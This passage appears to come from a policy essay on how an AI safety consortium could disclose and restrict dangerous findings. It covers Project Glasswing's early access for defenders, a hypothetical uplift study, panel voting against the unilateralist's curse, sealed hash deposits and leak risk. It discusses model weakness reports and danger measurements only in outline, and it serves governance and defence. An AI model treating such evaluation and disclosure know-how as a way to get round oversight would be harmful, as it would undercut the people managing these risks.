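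Developers will feel less pressure to fix the problem than they would under Project Zero's rule, because they know the worst details may never be published. The public announcement has to provide most of the pressure, so it should give the failure rate for each named model. The consortium should then repeat the test until the rates fall.

### Project Glasswing and the choice of defenders

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was dangerous because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In April 2026 Anthropic therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders first, as *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

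Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Repairs were much slower. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

Most of those reports were recent, but the gap between reports and patches has lasted. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of its findings in open-source software showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 known patches on 2 November. A head start helps defenders much less if they cannot use it to fix the flaws. A consortium that gives developers early warning should therefore budget for people to help the smaller ones with repairs.

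Project Glasswing also had trouble with confidentiality. Its first terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* quotes an Anthropic spokeswoman as saying the partners had originally asked for this. Organisations outside the programme might then be running software with a flaw that a partner already knew about, and American lawmakers worried that such restrictions could hinder wider defence, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Anthropic began letting partners share findings with regulators, maintainers, the public and others, as long as they disclosed them responsibly.

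Giving defenders early access was sensible, since releasing the model to everyone would have helped attackers while thousands of flaws were still unrepaired. It also left one company to decide who counted as a defender. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in June, and in October the company moved the programme's members into a new system with three levels of access. Anthropic had suggested at the launch that an independent body might be the best long-term home for such work. An international consortium could be that body if it published its reasons for admitting or refusing applicants.

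### A danger measurement and its public summary

A laboratory in Ottawa asks 200 people with no scientific training to attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task. Half of them can use a new AI model. Of these, 36 succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 without it.

On day 1 the Ottawa laboratory sends the full results to the developer's safety team, an independent panel and the government institute that would have to respond. A second laboratory examines the raw data and plans a repeat. Everyone else in the consortium learns only that the results exist. By day 90 the panel has approved a public summary. It states that the model roughly doubled untrained people's success at one type of dangerous task, and it reports how many people took part, how certain the result is and what the developer has done about it. It does not identify the task or the steps where the model helped.

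*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) recommends releasing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones. The summary tries to do that. A government can use it to demand better safeguards, while an attacker learns that the model is helpful but not what to ask it. Because the attacker also learns which model to try (an attention hazard), the panel might delay naming the model for a few weeks while the developer strengthens it.

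Ottawa should register the study when it begins, before anyone knows the result, listing the model's name and the date on which a summary will appear. If the consortium published reassuring results promptly and held back alarming ones, people would soon learn to take a delay as a sign of bad news. If the model gives no help, the summary can be much more detailed, though the panel should still check that the task description is harmless.

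### Who should decide?

Ottawa's researchers may understand the result best, but they should not decide alone whether to publish it. The main reason is a statistical effect that applies even when everybody means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally make a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and it soon becomes widely known.

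If any one of N laboratories can release a finding, the laboratory most optimistic about its safety determines whether it is released. If each laboratory has a probability p of misjudging a dangerous finding as safe and releasing it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 laboratories and a 5% chance of error at each, that is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

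Now suppose a panel of five decides, and at least three must vote for release. Each member errs 5% of the time, just as each laboratory does. There are ten ways to choose which three members are wrong, so the chance of exactly three mistakes is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the chance of four or five mistakes brings it to about 0.12%.

Giving every member a veto would produce the opposite error. If each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a safe and useful finding dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same curse in reverse and compare it to vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The table assumes that each laboratory has a 5% chance of making either mistake, independently of the others.

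| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous finding | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of 20 laboratories | 64% | almost zero |
| All 20 laboratories | almost zero | 64% |
| Three of a panel of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Four of a panel of five | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The panel can correct a wrong refusal at its next review, but it cannot undo a publication. This is a reason to require four votes to publish the details of a danger measurement, where a mistake could lead to deaths. Three votes should be enough for most weakness reports.

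These figures depend heavily on people's mistakes being independent. Panel members may all rely on the same faulty test or read the same persuasive memo from the developer. Suppose that a shared error misleads everyone 2% of the time, and that independent mistakes bring each person's total error rate to 5%. The chance that at least one of the 20 laboratories releases the dangerous finding then falls to about 47%. The three-vote panel's error rate rises from 0.1% to about 2%, roughly seventeen times as high. If all mistakes were shared, both probabilities would be 5%.

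In the mixed case, the panel is still much safer than 20 separate decisions, but adding more members of the same kind would hardly help. Appointing people from different fields and countries, and giving them evidence from two laboratories that used different tests, would be better.

A laboratory can also correct for the curse on its own. *The Unilateralist's Curse* shows that rational people who know others hold the same information will set a higher bar for acting, and that the bar should rise with the number of people. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a later online post, argues that readers often forget this and think the curse affects everyone. But few laboratories could calculate the right bar, and members of a consortium can consult one another instead.

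Laboratories often argue that withholding a finding is pointless because someone else will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A common panel can put that question into practice among the consortium's members, because its decision applies to all of them. It cannot bind outsiders, so if one is likely to make the same discovery, the panel should spend less time debating secrecy and more time speeding up repairs.

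A serious objection to requiring people to conform is that the majority may be wrong to withhold information. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember successful mavericks better than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote could include people affected by the decision as well as those able to act. For a consortium, the second point supports a panel drawn partly from outside the laboratories. A member who loses the vote should also be free to say publicly that it disagreed and to explain why in general terms, without revealing the finding.

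### Credit for work that others cannot read

Ottawa's researchers have a harder time getting credit than Lyon's because few people can read their work. A sealed, time-stamped deposit would at least prove when they did it. The laboratory runs its report through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the report produces a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the report from the string. The laboratory publishes the string on day 1. When it later releases the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

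Anthropic already does this for software flaws. On 2 November 2026, its public ledger held 7,349 such strings, some for flaws it had not yet reported to anyone. The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a string first appeared online. That may be adequate for a company's own list, but rival laboratories competing for a prize would need someone else to record the dates.

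A laboratory could also game the deposit system by sealing ten contradictory predictions and later opening only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder to hide, because a withdrawn entry stays on the list with a mark beside it. A consortium could do the same and publish how many entries each laboratory had withdrawn.

Sealed deposits might also make scientists more willing to ask for help. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice. A researcher who fears a rival will publish first has good reason to tell nobody. With a dated deposit, Ottawa could consult the panel on day 1, or even before starting the experiment, without giving up its claim to credit.

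The team can cite the public summary, as genome scientists cite a marker paper. When the panel lifts the restriction, the team can publish the full article with its list of authors. Until then, two or three reviewers with access could publish a signed statement that they had read the report and found the work sound.

None of this fully replaces an ordinary article. A deposit proves that a text existed on a certain date, but not that it is right. Other scientists cannot read a sealed report or build on it, and a hiring committee will struggle to compare it with a rival candidate's five publications. Some reports may stay sealed for a researcher's whole career. Laboratories should therefore always give doctoral students and junior researchers an open project alongside any restricted one. Funders could also let the panel write confidential references, though these would carry less weight than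 work that everyone can examine.

Two laboratories will sometimes find the same weakness within days of each other, especially now that AI tools do much of the searching. If both deposited sealed reports before the announcement, both teams should put their names on it, because a lead of a few days is a poor reason to give one team all the credit.

### What to keep from the genome project

The one-day limit would work well for sharing safety methods inside the consortium, but it should not apply to publication. Even for methods, a month's delay does little harm. It also doesn't give Lyon the kind of head start the Bermuda rule was meant to prevent, because Lyon already knows what its method is for.

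The consortium can adapt the genome project's index of planned work. Laboratories should list planned methods and tests in detail, so that two laboratories don't write the same test questions. For danger measurements, the public entry should give only the model and the date of the summary, because a detailed list of planned experiments would reveal promising attacks. Some duplication of these measurements is welcome, since a second measurement helps show whether the first was right.

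Repeat checks by a second centre are probably the most useful Human Genome Project practice to copy. Anthropic asked outside security firms to review 6,376 of the software flaws that its models had found, and they confirmed 94.2%. That is a good result, but about one in seventeen was wrong, which would waste a lot of maintainers' time. Checking AI findings is harder than reassembling DNA reads, because a developer may change or withdraw the model before the second centre can test it. The consortium would need developers to keep an unchanged copy available until the check is complete.

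Release by default, with a deadline, is also worth keeping. Every finding should have a date on which at least a summary becomes public. Anyone who wants to withhold the rest should have to justify it again at regular intervals. Otherwise a temporary restriction can last ten years, as it did for the pooled genetic statistics that the NIH removed from public access in 2008.

### Hidden errors and companies' interests

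Secrecy can protect the public, but it can also make a danger look greater than it is and slow down the people who could correct the error. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and wrote that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep anyone from making the toxin. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also limited how many laboratories could look for a treatment. When other laboratories finally received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

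A consortium could repeat this mistake when measuring how dangerous a model is. If only Ottawa and the developer saw the data, a badly designed experiment might lead governments to restrict a harmless model, or reassure them about a dangerous one. The second laboratory is there partly to prevent this. It should receive the actual materials, because a description would not be enough to find the fault.

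A public register also makes it harder for companies to keep bad news private. VulnCheck, a security company, used Anthropic's ledger to identify ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave the maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* register has a separate list for missed deadlines. On 3 November that list had six entries, five of them for Google's own Android software or Pixel phones.

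These registers let outsiders see that a finding was late without learning how to exploit it. They don't cover findings that a company never registered, so the consortium would still need evaluators inside the companies.

### Any wide circle leaks

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also applies to leaks. If each of ten organisations has a 1% chance of leaking a report before its release date, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 200 organisations, roughly the number Anthropic had invited into Project Glasswing by June, the chance is 87%. Most leaks would probably be careless, but an attacker can still use the information.

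This is a strong argument against sending everything to every member, but a much weaker one against sharing at all. Seoul's weakness report has to stay secret for only 45 days while three developers repair the fault, and part of it then becomes public. Other people may well discover the same fault in the meantime. A leak on day 30 would be unpleasant, but the developers would lose only about two weeks of secrecy.

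If the coordinator sends the test conversations only to the developers and gives governments only a description of the fault, most leaks will reveal little more than the announcement on day 45 would.

Ottawa's report is much more sensitive because the steps where the model helped may stay dangerous for as long as people can use the model. Even ten recipients may be too many. Ottawa should ask the panel which details the second laboratory and the developer need, and either keep the other details on a computer with no internet connection or avoid writing them down.
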